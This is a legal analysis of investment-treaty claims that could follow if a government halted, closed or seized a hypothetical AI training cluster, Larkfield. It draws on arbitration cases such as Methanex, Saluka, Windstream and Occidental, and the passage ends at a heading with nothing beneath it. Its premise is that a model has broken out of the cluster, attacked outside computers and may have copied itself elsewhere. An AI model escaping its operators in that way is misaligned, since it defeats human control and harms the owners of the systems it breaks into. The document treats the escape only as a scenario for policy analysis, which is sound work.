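Suppose that Larkfield's chips have a working life of five years and earn 30 per cent less each year than the year before. They would earn about 36 per cent of their lifetime income in the first year and 79 per cent in the first three. A 30-day halt at the start would cost roughly 3 per cent of that income, and twelve such halts in a row would cost more than a third. The figures are invented, but they show why losing the use of chips for a year can cost an investor a much larger share of their lifetime income than losing the use of a hotel for a year.

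A training run can lose its value within months. A model that would have led the market in March may be unremarkable by September, and customers who have signed long contracts with a competitor may not come back. The owner could therefore argue, with some support from past cases, that a temporary order had caused a permanent loss. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal said that an expropriation must generally be permanent, but made an exception for investments whose success depends on doing certain things at specific moments. A race to release a model fits that description quite well. In *Middle East Cement v. Egypt* (2002), the tribunal found that an import ban had expropriated a cement importer's rights under its licence. Both sides accepted that the company had lost those rights for at least four months.

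The usual reply is that tribunals look at the investment as a whole. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), Hungary had ended a power plant's long-term supply contract, and the tribunal refused to treat the contract as an investment separate from the plant. Otherwise, an owner could turn almost any loss into a total one by dividing its investment into small enough pieces. At Larkfield, the whole includes the land, the building and the grid connection, which might gain value while the chips lose theirs. One ruined training run, even a very expensive one, would not be substantially all of that investment. The head of S.D. Myers also testified that the delay destroyed his company's competitive advantage. The tribunal in that case thought this might affect the compensation for Canada's other breaches, but did not accept that it made the ban an expropriation.

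This reply would probably defeat most claims by Larkfield's owner over a short halt, but it is less convincing against a tenant. A foreign developer that had leased a hall for eighteen months to train a single model could lose nearly its whole investment in a halt that cost the landlord much less. Debt could also turn a partial loss into a total one, because a halt that bankrupted the local subsidiary might leave its shareholders with nothing. The state would surely argue that the borrowing caused that loss.

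### Requisition in an emergency

Many treaties have a separate article on losses caused by war, riots and similar events. In the basic version, the host state promises only to treat the investor no worse than its own nationals or other foreigners if it compensates them for such losses. Some treaties go further, such as Britain's with Sri Lanka, which also covers "a state of national emergency". It requires the state to return property that its forces or authorities requisition, or pay adequate compensation. The same applies to property that they destroy, unless they destroyed it in combat or the situation required its destruction.

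A clause like this could be very useful to an owner after a short seizure, because the owner would not have to prove a lasting loss. The exception for necessity covers only destruction. A government that destroyed Larkfield's chips because it had no other way to stop the model might owe nothing under the clause, while one that seized them for a month would have to pay. A halt would fall outside the clause, since the state would neither take nor destroy anything. The owner would also have to show that the incident was a national emergency, which would be easier if the government had formally declared one.

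The two best-known cases ended in awards for failure to protect property, not for requisition. In *AAPL v. Sri Lanka*, a Hong Kong company held shares in a shrimp farm that it said government forces had destroyed during an operation against rebels in 1987. The company could use the British treaty because the text provided for extension to territories such as Hong Kong (Perera and Dias, 1991, *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. v. The Republic of Sri Lanka*). According to the Cambridge summary *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd v. Republic of Sri Lanka* (2021), there was no conclusive evidence of who had caused the damage, so the company could not rely on the clause about destruction by state forces. The tribunal still held Sri Lanka liable because the government had not taken reasonable precautions, such as trying to remove suspected rebels from the farm peacefully before attacking. The company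 claimed $8 million and received $460,000, according to UNCTAD's *AAPL v. Sri Lanka*.

*AMT v. Zaire* arose after soldiers looted an American-owned battery business in Kinshasa in 1991 and again in 1993. In 1997 the tribunal held Zaire liable for failing to protect the business and awarded $9 million. Larkfield's owner could prove far more easily who was responsible for its loss, because a minister would have signed the order.

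### The four orders at Larkfield

Leaving defences aside, the 30-day halt is very unlikely to be an expropriation. The owner would keep the site and lose only a small share of its lifetime income, and an interruption of sixteen months was not enough in *S.D. Myers*. A complaint of unfair treatment would be more likely to succeed.

An open-ended halt would look much the same at first but could become an expropriation later. Tribunals recognise "creeping expropriation", in which a series of measures adds up to a taking, so a government could not avoid liability just by issuing one 30-day order after another. Because arbitration is slow, the tribunal would often know how long the halt had lasted. If Larkfield had restarted after six months, the owner would probably lose. If it were still idle after three years and the government had never set achievable conditions for restarting, the owner would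 have a good chance. Between those points the result is hard to predict and might depend on whether the government had kept reviewing the order and whether the owner could find a buyer.

Permanent closure would clearly last long enough, so the argument would be about what the owner had left. If Larkfield could no longer train models but could still run finished ones for customers, it might keep most of its value, and the claim would probably fail. If the order barred all computing, the owner would have an empty building, a valuable grid connection and several hundred thousand second-hand chips. Its expropriation claim would be weaker if a strong resale market reduced its loss, and stronger if export controls stopped it from selling the chips abroad. A tribunal may soon hear a similar dispute. White & Case reports that in June 2025 Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to cease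 all operations there on national security grounds, and that the company has threatened a treaty claim.

The owner has its strongest case if the state seizes the facility. If the state took title or kept possession indefinitely, that would be a direct expropriation. If it occupied the site for a year, *Wena* would be a helpful precedent for the owner. If it returned everything in good order after a month, a tribunal might well call the loss ephemeral, and the owner would do better to rely on a requisition clause if its treaty had one.

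The state could also take control of a facility without taking ownership. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a law on the availability of goods against Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech. An interim chief executive later took over, and most of the shares went into a trust. Wingtech has given notice of a treaty dispute, according to White & Case. If a government put its own manager in charge of Larkfield, the owner could make a similar complaint even though it still held all the shares.

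Seizing only the models might not deprive the owner of much. If officials copied the weights and left the originals, the company could still use and sell its model, and the loss would be small if they studied the copy in a secure laboratory and then deleted it. But a secret model is valuable partly because nobody else has it, so giving the copy to a domestic competitor could destroy much of its worth. Even then, a tribunal that looked at the investment as a whole might find no expropriation, because the owner would still have a working cluster.

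## When does the police powers doctrine remove the duty to pay?

Under the police powers doctrine, good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation to protect the public is not expropriation, so the state owes no compensation for it. For example, a city that closes a restaurant for poisoning its customers does not have to compensate the owner. The doctrine differs from security exceptions and the defence of necessity, which excuse conduct that would otherwise break a treaty. It would give a government a good defence to an expropriation claim over a halt at Larkfield, but a much weaker one over a seizure. In either case, the owner could still claim unfair treatment.

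### From petrol to cigarette packets

The best-known statement of the rule comes from *Methanex v. United States*, a dispute over California's ban on MTBE, a petrol additive that helps fuel burn more cleanly. MTBE had leaked from underground tanks into the state's water. The state legislature commissioned a study from the University of California, and public hearings followed. In March 1999 the governor ordered a ban by the end of 2002, according to *The final decision in Methanex v. United States* (2005). Methanex, a Canadian company that made methanol, an ingredient of MTBE, claimed about $970 million under NAFTA (*Methanex Corporation v. United States of America, Final Award*, 2017). It alleged that the governor wanted to help an American ethanol producer that had donated to his campaign.

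In *Methanex v. US, Final Award*, Rowley, Veeder and Reisman (2005) rejected Methanex's expropriation claim. They held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, enacted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had given the investor "specific commitments" not to regulate in this way. California had given none, and Methanex had entered a market where regulators commonly restricted chemicals. The tribunal also found it had no jurisdiction over the claim, so its famous statement of the rule was only an alternative ground.

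*Saluka v. Czech Republic* (2006) applied the doctrine to a company that had lost nearly all of its investment. Saluka, a Dutch company in Japan's Nomura group, held a large block of shares in IPB, a major Czech bank that was short of capital and losing deposits. On Friday 16 June 2000 the central bank appointed an administrator with all the powers of IPB's management, and by Monday a competitor had bought the business. The tribunal accepted that this had destroyed the value of Saluka's investment but held that it was a lawful use of regulatory power, giving weight to the reasons the central bank had recorded at the time. It admitted that international law does not clearly distinguish regulation from a taking, so each tribunal has to decide on the facts.

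The Czech Republic still lost the case on fair treatment, because it had helped other large banks with their bad loans and had dealt unfairly with IPB. UNCTAD's *Saluka v. Czech Republic* lists a claim of $1.9 billion and an outcome of 6 billion Czech crowns ($281 million).

*Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) concerned lindane, an insecticide that farmers used on canola seed. Canada's pesticide regulator reviewed lindane's safety and ended an American company's registrations for it. According to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, the expropriation claim failed because lindane was a small part of the business of the company's Canadian subsidiary, and because the regulator had validly used police powers to protect health and the environment.

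Philip Morris brought its claim against Uruguay under Uruguay's treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the front and back of cigarette packets and had limited each brand to a single variety, so the company could no longer sell several kinds of Marlboro. The ICSID tribunal in *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl v. Oriental Republic of Uruguay* (2016) dismissed every claim. According to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, it found that the business had kept enough value to rule out indirect expropriation, and that Uruguay had acted in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim. The tribunal awarded Uruguay $7 million towards its costs.

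The Swiss treaty did not mention police powers. The tribunal read the doctrine into it because a treaty must be interpreted alongside other rules of international law that bind both countries. A government facing a claim under an old treaty can make the same argument.

According to *Philip Morris Brands Sarl v Oriental Republic of Uruguay*, a case note published by Cambridge, the tribunal held that a trademark lets its owner stop others from using it but gives the owner no right to use it. A government could similarly argue that intellectual property in a model lets the developer stop others from copying it but does not guarantee permission to run it.

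These cases are a little less helpful to governments than they look. Chemtura and Philip Morris had each kept most of their business, so both expropriation claims would have failed even without the doctrine. The two tribunals also shared a member, James Crawford. Only *Saluka* used the doctrine to excuse a nearly total loss. No investment tribunal has to follow another's decision.

### When only the effect counts

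A rival view, often called the sole effects doctrine, holds that a state must pay if its measure removes substantially all of an investment's value, whatever its reasons. Supporters often cite *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica*, where protecting wildlife did not reduce the duty to pay for a coastal estate. Costa Rica had expropriated the estate in 1978 to enlarge a national park. Both sides accepted that the state owed compensation, but they disputed the amount for two decades, until the tribunal set it at $16 million, including interest, in 2000.

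There is a strong case for making the state pay when it takes land for a public park. Costa Rica admitted the taking and never claimed to be merely regulating, so the tribunal had to decide how much compensation it owed. The award therefore offers little guidance on halting an AI facility, though it is much more relevant to seizing one.

*Metalclad v. Mexico*, also decided in 2000, is less favorable to governments. The tribunal held that an ecological decree covering an American company's waste site was itself an expropriation, and that it did not need to consider why the governor had issued the decree. Most later tribunals have paid at least some attention to purpose. If a tribunal followed *Metalclad*, the government would have to compensate the owner for a permanent ban on all computing at Larkfield, even if the danger had been real. A 30-day halt would still cost the owner too little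 to count as an expropriation.

The tribunal in *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003) took a middle course by weighing the burden on the investor against the aim of the measure, a proportionality test it adopted from the European Court of Human Rights. A Spanish company had bought a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo. In 1998 the environmental agency refused to renew the landfill's permit and ordered the site to close, citing breaches such as accepting too much waste.

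The company had lost the whole value of the landfill, yet the authorities had treated the breaches as minor, nobody had shown a serious danger to health or the environment, and the company had agreed to move the site. The tribunal concluded that the agency had mainly responded to local protests, which did not amount to an emergency. Mexico had to pay about $5.5 million. If a model had really broken out of Larkfield, the government would have a much better case than Mexico had, but if officials closed the site because the public was frightened, the government might also have to pay.

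### The doctrine in newer treaties

Many treaties signed since the early 2000s include a version of the doctrine, usually in an annex. In American treaties, such as the one with Rwanda, the annex directs the tribunal to consider a measure's economic impact, its interference with the investor's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. It then provides that non-discriminatory regulatory actions "designed and applied" to protect public welfare, such as health, safety and the environment, are not indirect expropriation, "except in rare circumstances".

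"Designed and applied" sets two conditions. A law might be designed for safety, but if officials enforced it only against one foreign company, they would not be applying it for that purpose.

The American text does not explain what counts as a rare circumstance. The agreement between Canada and the European Union (CETA) is more helpful. Its exception covers a measure whose impact is so severe in light of its purpose that it appears "manifestly excessive". This is still a test of proportion, but it favours the state, because a measure that is only somewhat excessive remains protected. Permanently closing Larkfield over a fault that engineers had fixed within a week might be manifestly excessive, but stopping the chips while they looked for the fault would not be.

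Neither annex lists due process as a condition, although the *Methanex* tribunal did. An owner who had no hearing would have to claim unfair treatment, or use the lack of a hearing as evidence of bad faith.

Some owners can choose between an old treaty and a new one. If Larkfield were in Britain and a Singapore company owned it, the company might be able to rely on either the 1975 treaty, which has no such annex, or the CPTPP, which has one much like the American version. Its lawyers would probably prefer the 1975 treaty, and Britain would then have to argue, as Uruguay did, that the doctrine applies even without an annex.

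### Applying the test to Larkfield

No single award sets out a complete test, but taken together the cases and annexes suggest that a government should be able to show:

- a real public purpose
- good faith
- no discrimination against foreign owners
- due process
- a burden on the owner that is in proportion to the danger

Stopping a model that is attacking outside computers is plainly a public purpose. Good faith may be more disputed. McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, argues that AI gives a strong advantage to whoever moves first, which may tempt governments into protectionism. Larkfield's owner would look for emails in which officials discussed helping a domestic competitor. But the *Chemtura* tribunal made the investor prove bad faith and called the standard of proof demanding.

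To decide whether the shutdown was discriminatory, the tribunal would look for clusters in a similar position. If a locally owned site ran the same model and stayed open, the government would need a good explanation. If Larkfield was the only site with an incident, the tribunal would have no real comparison to make.

An emergency order leaves little time for due process beforehand, but a government can provide much of it afterwards. Canada's regulator had given Chemtura little time to comment on the draft results of its review. The tribunal looked at the whole process and counted a later review by an independent board in Canada's favour, even though the board had criticised the regulator. A panel that heard Larkfield's owner within a week or two and had the power to lift the halt would also help the government. Lightfoot and colleagues expect tribunals to focus more on whether the process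 was fair than on whether the government reached the right result.

Whether a shutdown is proportionate depends mostly on how long it lasts and whether a milder measure would have worked. If officials could have contained the model by disconnecting one hall from the internet, shutting down the entire site for a year would be hard to justify.

A promise to the investor could also weaken the defence. If ministers had attracted the investor with a signed undertaking not to restrict training at the site, the investor could rely on the exception for specific commitments. A speech welcoming AI investment would probably not be enough. Without such an undertaking, the reasoning in *Methanex v. US, Final Award* would help the state, because a developer that builds a gigawatt cluster today knows that governments are debating how to control AI.

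### How much evidence of danger?

Tribunals have not required governments to prove that their scientists were right. Methanex attacked the University of California's study, but the tribunal asked only whether the study's conclusions were "so faulty" that they must have been an excuse for something else, and found that they were not.

The scientific dispute in *Chemtura* was closer. The review board thought the regulator had been wrong to add a tenfold safety factor when it assessed the risk to workers. Canada's expert witness replied that scientists often disagree about such factors, and that about half of the exposure estimates would have failed even with a smaller one. The tribunal did not choose between these views but, Nedeva notes, took account of the specialised scientific judgements that such agencies have to make. In the Uruguay case, the tribunal wrote that governments deserve "great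 deference" on public health, as quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016).

A government in an AI emergency might have less evidence of the risk. Nobody seriously disputed that smoking kills, and MTBE was already in the water, so the disagreements were mostly about the size of a known risk or the best way to reduce it. Experts may disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all, so a tribunal might defer less to the government than one did to Uruguay.

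Lightfoot and colleagues are more optimistic for states. They suggest that a state could restrict AI because of untested risks, or while it investigates, and that claims against measures with a legitimate basis would probably fail. One of their examples is Denmark's investigation of 262 Chinese-made buses that the manufacturer could access remotely. But investigating buses imposes a much smaller burden than stopping a cluster that cost tens of billions of dollars.

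A government should need less certainty about a risk to justify a measure that costs the owner less. Suppose that a disaster at Larkfield would cost the public $500 billion, and that either a 30-day halt or permanent closure would certainly prevent it. A halt that cost the owner $1.5 billion would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 0.3 per cent. Permanent closure at a cost of $40 billion would need a chance above 8 per cent. The figures are invented and tribunals do not decide cases this way, but the example shows how two experts who disagree about the risk could both support a short halt.

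Under World Trade Organization rules on food safety, a country may act provisionally on the information it has when the science is insufficient, but it must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. An investment tribunal would not have to apply those rules to a data centre, though it might well find them persuasive. A 30-day halt while engineers examined the model would fit the rules, but an open-ended halt with no investigation would be much harder to defend on the same evidence.

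The government at Larkfield can point to an actual incident, not only a forecast, because the model has already broken into other computers. Logs from those machines and a written assessment by the advisers would probably be enough for a short halt, even if experts disagreed about what the model would have done next. A worrying laboratory test with no incident would be weaker evidence, but might still be enough. A minister's general belief that advanced AI is dangerous would be a poor reason to stop one company's cluster and leave its competitors running.

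The evidence also needs to date from the time of the order. Advice contradicting the minister, such as an official's in *S.D. Myers*, tends to emerge when the parties exchange documents. One dissenting memo would not defeat the government's case, since *Chemtura* shows that a state can win despite real disagreement among experts, but having nothing on file to support the minister would be a serious problem.

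### Does an order against one cluster count as regulation?

A halt at Larkfield could count as regulation even though it would name one company rather than set a rule for the whole industry. The order in *Saluka* also named one company, and the tribunal treated it as regulation because the central bank was using powers that it held over every bank. The American annex refers to regulatory "actions" and CETA to "measures", and either word can cover a single order. Mexico lost *Tecmed* after closing a single landfill, but it lost because its reasons for the closure were poor.

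An order against one company would still attract more suspicion than a general rule. Lightfoot and colleagues warn that burdens which are "swiftly implemented and narrowly targeted" are likely to lead to claims, and an emergency halt would be both. A law that set out in advance when any cluster must stop would make the order look much more like ordinary enforcement, but Britain has no such law. Ministers could rely on the Civil Contingencies Act, which is a general statute, but it contains no standard for deciding when a training cluster is too dangerous to run.

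### Why a seizure is harder to defend

The annexes help only with indirect expropriation, so they would not cover a lasting seizure, which is direct. A tribunal would probably follow *Santa Elena* and order compensation however good the state's reason. A government that seized Larkfield would also gain something valuable, several hundred thousand chips and perhaps a leading AI model, whereas Canada gained nothing from its ban in *S.D. Myers*. Proportionality would be a problem too, because the owner could ask why a halt was not enough.

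The government might reply that only physical control could contain the model. The operator might be unwilling to stop it or have lost control of its own systems. Staff abroad might be able to restart the chips remotely. Officials might also need to examine the original machines before anyone wiped them, to find out where the model had copied itself.

The law gives this reply some support. Customs officers confiscate smuggled weapons and health inspectors destroy contaminated food, and international law does not normally treat either as expropriation. *Saluka* is a better precedent, because the Czech administrator took complete control of a bank and sold its business, yet the tribunal found no expropriation. But the central bank was using an established procedure for failing banks, and no country has an equivalent for AI clusters that a tribunal would recognise as routine.

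The argument would also cover only as much control as the danger required. A state would have a fairly good defence if its officials held the building for three weeks, let the company's engineers watch, isolated the model and handed everything back. It might even justify destroying the model's weights, though less easily if the company had safe copies elsewhere, since destroying one copy would then achieve little. If officials kept the chips afterwards to train a government model, the state could no longer justify the seizure as containment and should expect to pay.

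The dispute over Nexperia, the Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, may be the first to test part of this argument. The Dutch government justified its emergency order by citing "serious governance shortcomings" and the need to protect important technology in Europe. Lightfoot and colleagues report that the company is threatening an $8 billion claim.

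## Would a sudden order breach fair and equitable treatment?

A government that halted Larkfield could defeat an expropriation claim and still have to pay for treating the owner unfairly. Expropriation depends mainly on what the owner lost, while fair and equitable treatment (FET) depends mainly on how the state behaved. In *S.D. Myers*, the tribunal found Canada's ban unfair but too short to be an expropriation. An overnight order based on good evidence would probably not breach FET by itself. The state runs a greater risk in the following months if officials leave the owner waiting without making a decision.

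### Two versions of the promise

Some treaties make FET a free-standing right. The treaty between the United States and Ecuador, quoted in the award in *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2012), provides that investments "shall at all times be accorded fair and equitable treatment". It adds that their treatment must never fall below what international law requires, so a tribunal may expect more than that minimum. The United States' treaty with Argentina has the same wording, so this version would apply to an American owner if Larkfield were in Argentina.

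NAFTA promised "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In 2001 its three governments issued a binding interpretation that limited this to the customary minimum standard, the basic treatment that every state owes foreigners even without a treaty. Newer American treaties and the CPTPP use similar language. The agreement between Canada and the European Union instead lists the kinds of conduct that count as a breach, such as manifest arbitrariness and a fundamental failure of due process.

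The minimum standard sounds much easier for a state to meet, but the two versions can be close in practice. Governments often argue that only outrageous conduct breaches the minimum standard, citing *Neer*, a 1926 decision about Mexico's investigation of an American's killing. Canada made a similar argument in *Windstream v. Canada*, a dispute over offshore wind. In the 2016 award, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration published, the tribunal gave *Neer* little weight because it had not concerned an investor. Neither side had produced evidence of how states behave, so the tribunal relied on earlier NAFTA awards and asked whether Canada's conduct was unfair on the facts.

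### The moratorium on Lake Ontario

*Windstream* is probably the most useful precedent for a halt at Larkfield, because the province of Ontario stopped a project over scientific uncertainty and promised that the project could go ahead later.

Windstream, an American company, planned to build 130 turbines in Lake Ontario, totalling 300 megawatts. In August 2010 it signed a contract to sell the electricity at a fixed price to the Ontario Power Authority, a public body. Ontario had not yet decided how far from shore turbines had to be, and two thirds of the comments in a public consultation opposed offshore wind.

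On 11 February 2011 officials told Windstream by phone that there were too many gaps in the science to build wind farms in freshwater lakes. The company had been expecting an announcement about the distance from shore. The officials said its project was not cancelled and would proceed once the studies were complete. The same day, the government announced that it was not proceeding with offshore wind.

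The government then left the Power Authority to negotiate with Windstream without instructions. The Authority did not accept the company's proposal to build a solar project instead, and the government did not accept a proposal to turn the wind farm into a research project, which would have kept the moratorium in place while addressing the scientific questions. By May 2012 the delay had given the Authority a right to cancel the contract, and Windstream could no longer raise finance. Ontario carried out some studies but did not follow through on many of its research plans, in some cases for lack of money. At the hearing, Canada's lawyers confirmed that the province planned no more research.

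The tribunal held that neither Ontario's moratorium on offshore wind nor the process behind it was wrongful. Canada breached the minimum standard of treatment because Ontario did not resolve Windstream's position within a reasonable time. The province could have finished the research and revived the contract, or ruled out offshore wind and ended the contract lawfully, but it did neither. The expropriation claim failed because the contract was still formally in force and Windstream still had its CAD 6 million security deposit. Windstream had claimed about CAD 475 million, according to Global Affairs Canada. The tribunal awarded it CAD 25.2 million, plus CAD 2.9 million in costs.

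The moratorium continued, and in 2020 the Power Authority's successor cancelled the contract. Windstream brought a second claim, for up to CAD 333 million. Transnational Dispute Management's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026) records that the new tribunal found no further breach and awarded nothing. An owner that wins once over a long halt may not be paid again if the halt continues.

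The government at Larkfield should therefore start resolving the uncertainty as soon as it has stopped the chips. It should pay for an investigation, set conditions for restarting, and give one official the authority to decide whether the owner has met them. If it concludes that the site can never reopen, it should tell the owner while the chips are still worth selling. The tribunal in *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, a mining dispute, also faulted a state for years of indecision. A reasonable time for a decision would probably be shorter for a training cluster than for a wind farm, because chips become obsolete.

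The government should also check for contracts that the halt might disrupt. Ontario's moratorium triggered a cancellation clause, and a halt at Larkfield might let the grid company reassign an unused connection or let lenders demand early repayment. Ministers may have little control over the lenders, but they could often tell the grid company to keep the connection open.

### What officials promised

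Owners often argue that the state disappointed their "legitimate expectations", meaning expectations that the state's promises created and they relied on. Quinn Emanuel advises that a written undertaking about a named project, from an official with the authority to give it, is much stronger than promotional statements or a favourable law alone. Tribunals also consider whether the investor knew that the rules might change, and whether the state eased the change with transitional measures.

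Spain's solar and wind disputes show that breaking promises to investors can be expensive. A 2007 decree guaranteed producers a fixed price for the life of their installations. After the financial crisis, Spain replaced that price with a lower regulated return, including for plants already built, and investors brought more than fifty claims worth over $10 billion in total. According to Quinn Emanuel, investors with individual assurances won, while those who relied only on the general law tended to lose. This distinction is a little too simple, because the 2007 decree was itself a general law and investors have won a large majority of the awards.

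As with the police powers doctrine, a signed undertaking not to restrict training at Larkfield would weaken the state's case far more than a welcoming speech would, though a tribunal might still doubt that the two sides meant it to cover an emergency. The treaty's wording matters too. Under the CPTPP, a state does not breach FET merely by acting against an investor's expectations, and the United States told the *Windstream* tribunal that the minimum standard contains no separate duty to respect them.

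Safety approvals can also create expectations. Suppose a government laboratory had tested the model at Larkfield and cleared it two weeks before the breakout. The owner would surely rely on that clearance in arbitration, much as the American quarrying company Vulcan relied on environmental certificates against Mexico. Mexican authorities closed part of Vulcan's limestone operation in 2018 and the rest in May 2022, citing environmental damage, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico gets favorable ruling in Vulcan trade accord violation case*. Vulcan pointed out in a pleading, published by Transnational Dispute Management, that the same regulator had given it six certificates for outstanding environmental performance, most recently in 2016.

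Vulcan sought more than $1.7 billion, but the tribunal awarded compensation only for the closure of one site in January 2018, according to Mining Weekly's *Mexico to pay Vulcan Materials less than 1% of arbitration claim*. *Split Tribunal Awards Mining Company $15.8M In NAFTA Claim Against Mexico* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that the tribunal found other breaches but awarded no damages for them. Vulcan therefore won no money for the 2022 shutdown, despite the certificates. Larkfield's certificate would be weaker still, because the breakout is new information that the laboratory did not have.

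### Arbitrary orders and uncertain science

An order can be unlawful in the host state without being arbitrary under international law. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an American-owned electronics factory that was about to close. An Italian authority later annulled the requisition, but in 1989 the International Court of Justice held that it was not arbitrary. The court described arbitrariness as a wilful disregard of due process, and the mayor had given reasons and acted within a legal system that allowed appeals. A state would have a similar defence if a minister, acting in haste, misread an emergency statute and ordered an AI facility to shut down.

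Confusion inside a government does not by itself breach fair and equitable treatment. Ontario's environment minister testified that he decided against offshore wind on the spot because his deputy could not answer questions about issues like drinking water. More than two weeks later, other officials were still writing that Windstream's project would go ahead. The *Windstream* tribunal also found that electricity prices and an approaching election had probably influenced the moratorium. It still did not find the decision a breach, because a genuine scientific concern was at least part of the reason and no evidence showed that the other motives were the main ones.

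Investors will look for those other motives anyway. The contents page of Legacy Vulcan's *Memorial de Reclamación Subordinada* lists a politically motivated shutdown, bad faith and a lack of due process as separate arguments. At Larkfield, the investor's lawyers would search for messages about the site's electricity use, local protests or a coming election. A few such messages would not defeat the government's case if the record also contained the advisers' account of the breakout.

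Tribunals are generally reluctant to second-guess scientists. In *Windstream*, the tribunal accepted that Ontario could reasonably want more research before choosing a safe distance for turbines in a lake, without deciding whether the turbines were dangerous. A tribunal should be equally willing to accept that engineers needed time to find out what a model had done.

But a government that has said it needs more evidence has a weaker claim to deference if it makes no effort to collect any. If ministers halted Larkfield because nobody could say how far the model had got, and a year later they had not examined the logs, they could hardly keep relying on that uncertainty. Deference to technical judgement also does little to excuse officials who ignored their own experts, hid the real reason for an order or enforced it against only one of two equally dangerous sites.

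### No time for a hearing

Owners normally expect notice of the case against them and a chance to answer it before the state acts. In an emergency, a hearing could give the model time to spread, and a warning could let somebody move or delete evidence. No sensible tribunal would require either. Windstream's situation was far less urgent, yet it learned of the moratorium on the day it became public, and on that point the tribunal said only that Ontario could have been more open.

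A prompt hearing afterwards would help the state here too, if the owner received written reasons and enough of the technical evidence to challenge them. Britain's rejected NC12 amendment would have been weak on this point, because it gave an operator who obeyed the order no express right to go to court. The operator could have asked for judicial review, but a court reviewing whether the order was lawful might not decide whether the chips were safe to restart.

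Secrecy would make a fair hearing harder. Officials might not want to reveal how they detected the breakout, or which vulnerability the model had used. They could show the evidence to a few of the owner's engineers with security clearance, or let an independent expert examine it. If they gave the owner no evidence for months, a tribunal might conclude that the hearing was a formality.

### The harshest option

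*Occidental v. Ecuador* is the leading example of a state that had a right to act but lost because its response was disproportionate. Occidental, an American oil company, had a contract to operate in an area of Ecuador called Block 15. In 2000 it agreed to transfer a 40 per cent interest to another company, AEC, without the approval that Ecuadorian law required. The law allowed the minister to end the contract for this breach. In May 2006 Ecuador did so with immediate effect and ordered Occidental to hand over all its Block 15 assets.

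The tribunal found that Occidental had been negligent, though not dishonest, so the company could not claim a legitimate expectation that the minister would leave the contract alone. But ending the contract was disproportionate and therefore breached FET (Martin 2014, *Proportionality and the Fair and Equitable Treatment Standard*). The transfer had caused Ecuador no economic harm, and the government would very probably have approved it if asked, according to IISD's *Awards and Decisions*. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Occidental v Ecuador Partial Annulment Decision Upholds the State's Liability* (2015) lists three milder options the tribunal identified: charging a transfer fee, improving the contract's terms in Ecuador's favour, or negotiating a settlement. Deterring other companies was a legitimate aim, but it did not justify taking the whole investment.

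Cheng and Bento, in *ICSID's Largest Award in History*, put the damages at $1.77 billion before interest. A committee later annulled part of the award but left the finding of liability in place.

Wallach and Beachy (2012), in *Occidental v. Ecuador Award Spotlights Perils of Investor-State System*, a memo for the American campaign group Public Citizen, accused the tribunal of fabricating its proportionality test. They have a point, because the treaty's FET clause does not mention proportionality and the passage the tribunal quoted from *Tecmed* was about expropriation. But Ecuador's own law required ministers to act proportionately, as the state's expert accepted, and other tribunals had already read the same duty into FET. A government facing a free-standing FET clause should assume the tribunal will apply the test.

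Ecuador punished a company for something it had done years earlier, whereas a halt at Larkfield would prevent future harm. A serious danger can justify a heavy burden even on an owner who did nothing wrong. The tribunal would still ask about milder options, such as stopping one training run or placing inspectors in the control room. On the night of the order, officials should record why each of these would fail, even if they have time for only one line on each.

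Permanent closure would look much more like *Occidental* if its real purpose were punishment. Suppose the operator had reported the breakout six hours late, engineers had since fixed the fault, and ministers closed Larkfield for good as a warning to others. The owner would have a strong claim even if a statute expressly allowed closure for late reporting.

### When the domestic cluster keeps running

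National treatment, the separate promise not to favour local investors, applies only between investors "in like circumstances", in NAFTA's words. Suppose a domestic company owns Northmoor, another gigawatt cluster, and the government leaves it running while Larkfield is shut down. Larkfield's owner would have to show that the two sites were comparable and that the government had treated it worse. If it succeeded, the state could owe compensation for the business Larkfield lost, including any that moved to Northmoor.

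The result would depend heavily on which sites the tribunal compared. Windstream complained that Ontario had compensated TransCanada, a Canadian company, and given it a new project after cancelling its gas-fired power plant. The tribunal refused to compare the two companies because the moratorium applied only to offshore wind and TransCanada had no offshore wind contract. Vulcan also failed to show that Mexico had treated it worse than its Mexican competitors, according to Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026). Lightfoot and colleagues expect technology companies to struggle with this test because their products and business models differ so much.

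Two clusters that rent similar chips to the same customers are much easier to compare than a wind farm and a gas plant. The government would have to show that they posed different risks. It might rely on any of these facts:

- Northmoor's logs show no sign of a breakout.
- Northmoor is training a much less capable model, or only runs finished ones.
- Its operator can cut it off from outside networks quickly and has tested the procedure.
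- Hospitals or emergency services depend on it, so stopping it would itself be dangerous.

Northmoor's tax payments, political connections or status as a national champion would not justify treating it differently from Larkfield, because they have nothing to do with the danger. A difference in risk may disappear. Halting only Larkfield could be reasonable on the first night but unreasonable a week later, if investigators found that Northmoor was training the same model with the same fault.

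Foreign control is a harder case. Ministers might argue that Larkfield is riskier because its parent could restart the chips from abroad, either by choice or on another government's orders. That could be a real security concern, but acting on it would come very close to treating the owner worse for being foreign. The argument would be more convincing if officials had evidence of remote access at Larkfield and applied the same rule to domestically owned clusters with administrators overseas.

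A tribunal might not require proof that officials meant to favour the local company. Windstream argued that earlier NAFTA awards required no such proof, while Canada and the United States replied that the treaty prohibited only discrimination based on nationality. The tribunal did not need to decide the point. It would therefore help Larkfield's owner to have evidence of intent as well as of unequal treatment. It would help the government to inspect Northmoor before anyone questions why it is still operating.

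## What happened when states closed nuclear, coal and gas operations?

Governments have closed nuclear reactors, coal plants and Europe's largest gas field over safety or climate concerns, and several owners have responded with treaty claims. No owner is known to have won an award. The one large payment, €1.425 billion to the Swedish energy company Vattenfall, came from a settlement that probably owed more to Germany's constitutional court than to arbitration. Germany's reactor shutdown is the closest precedent for a halt at Larkfield because it began with an emergency order a week after an accident.

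### Three months at Biblis

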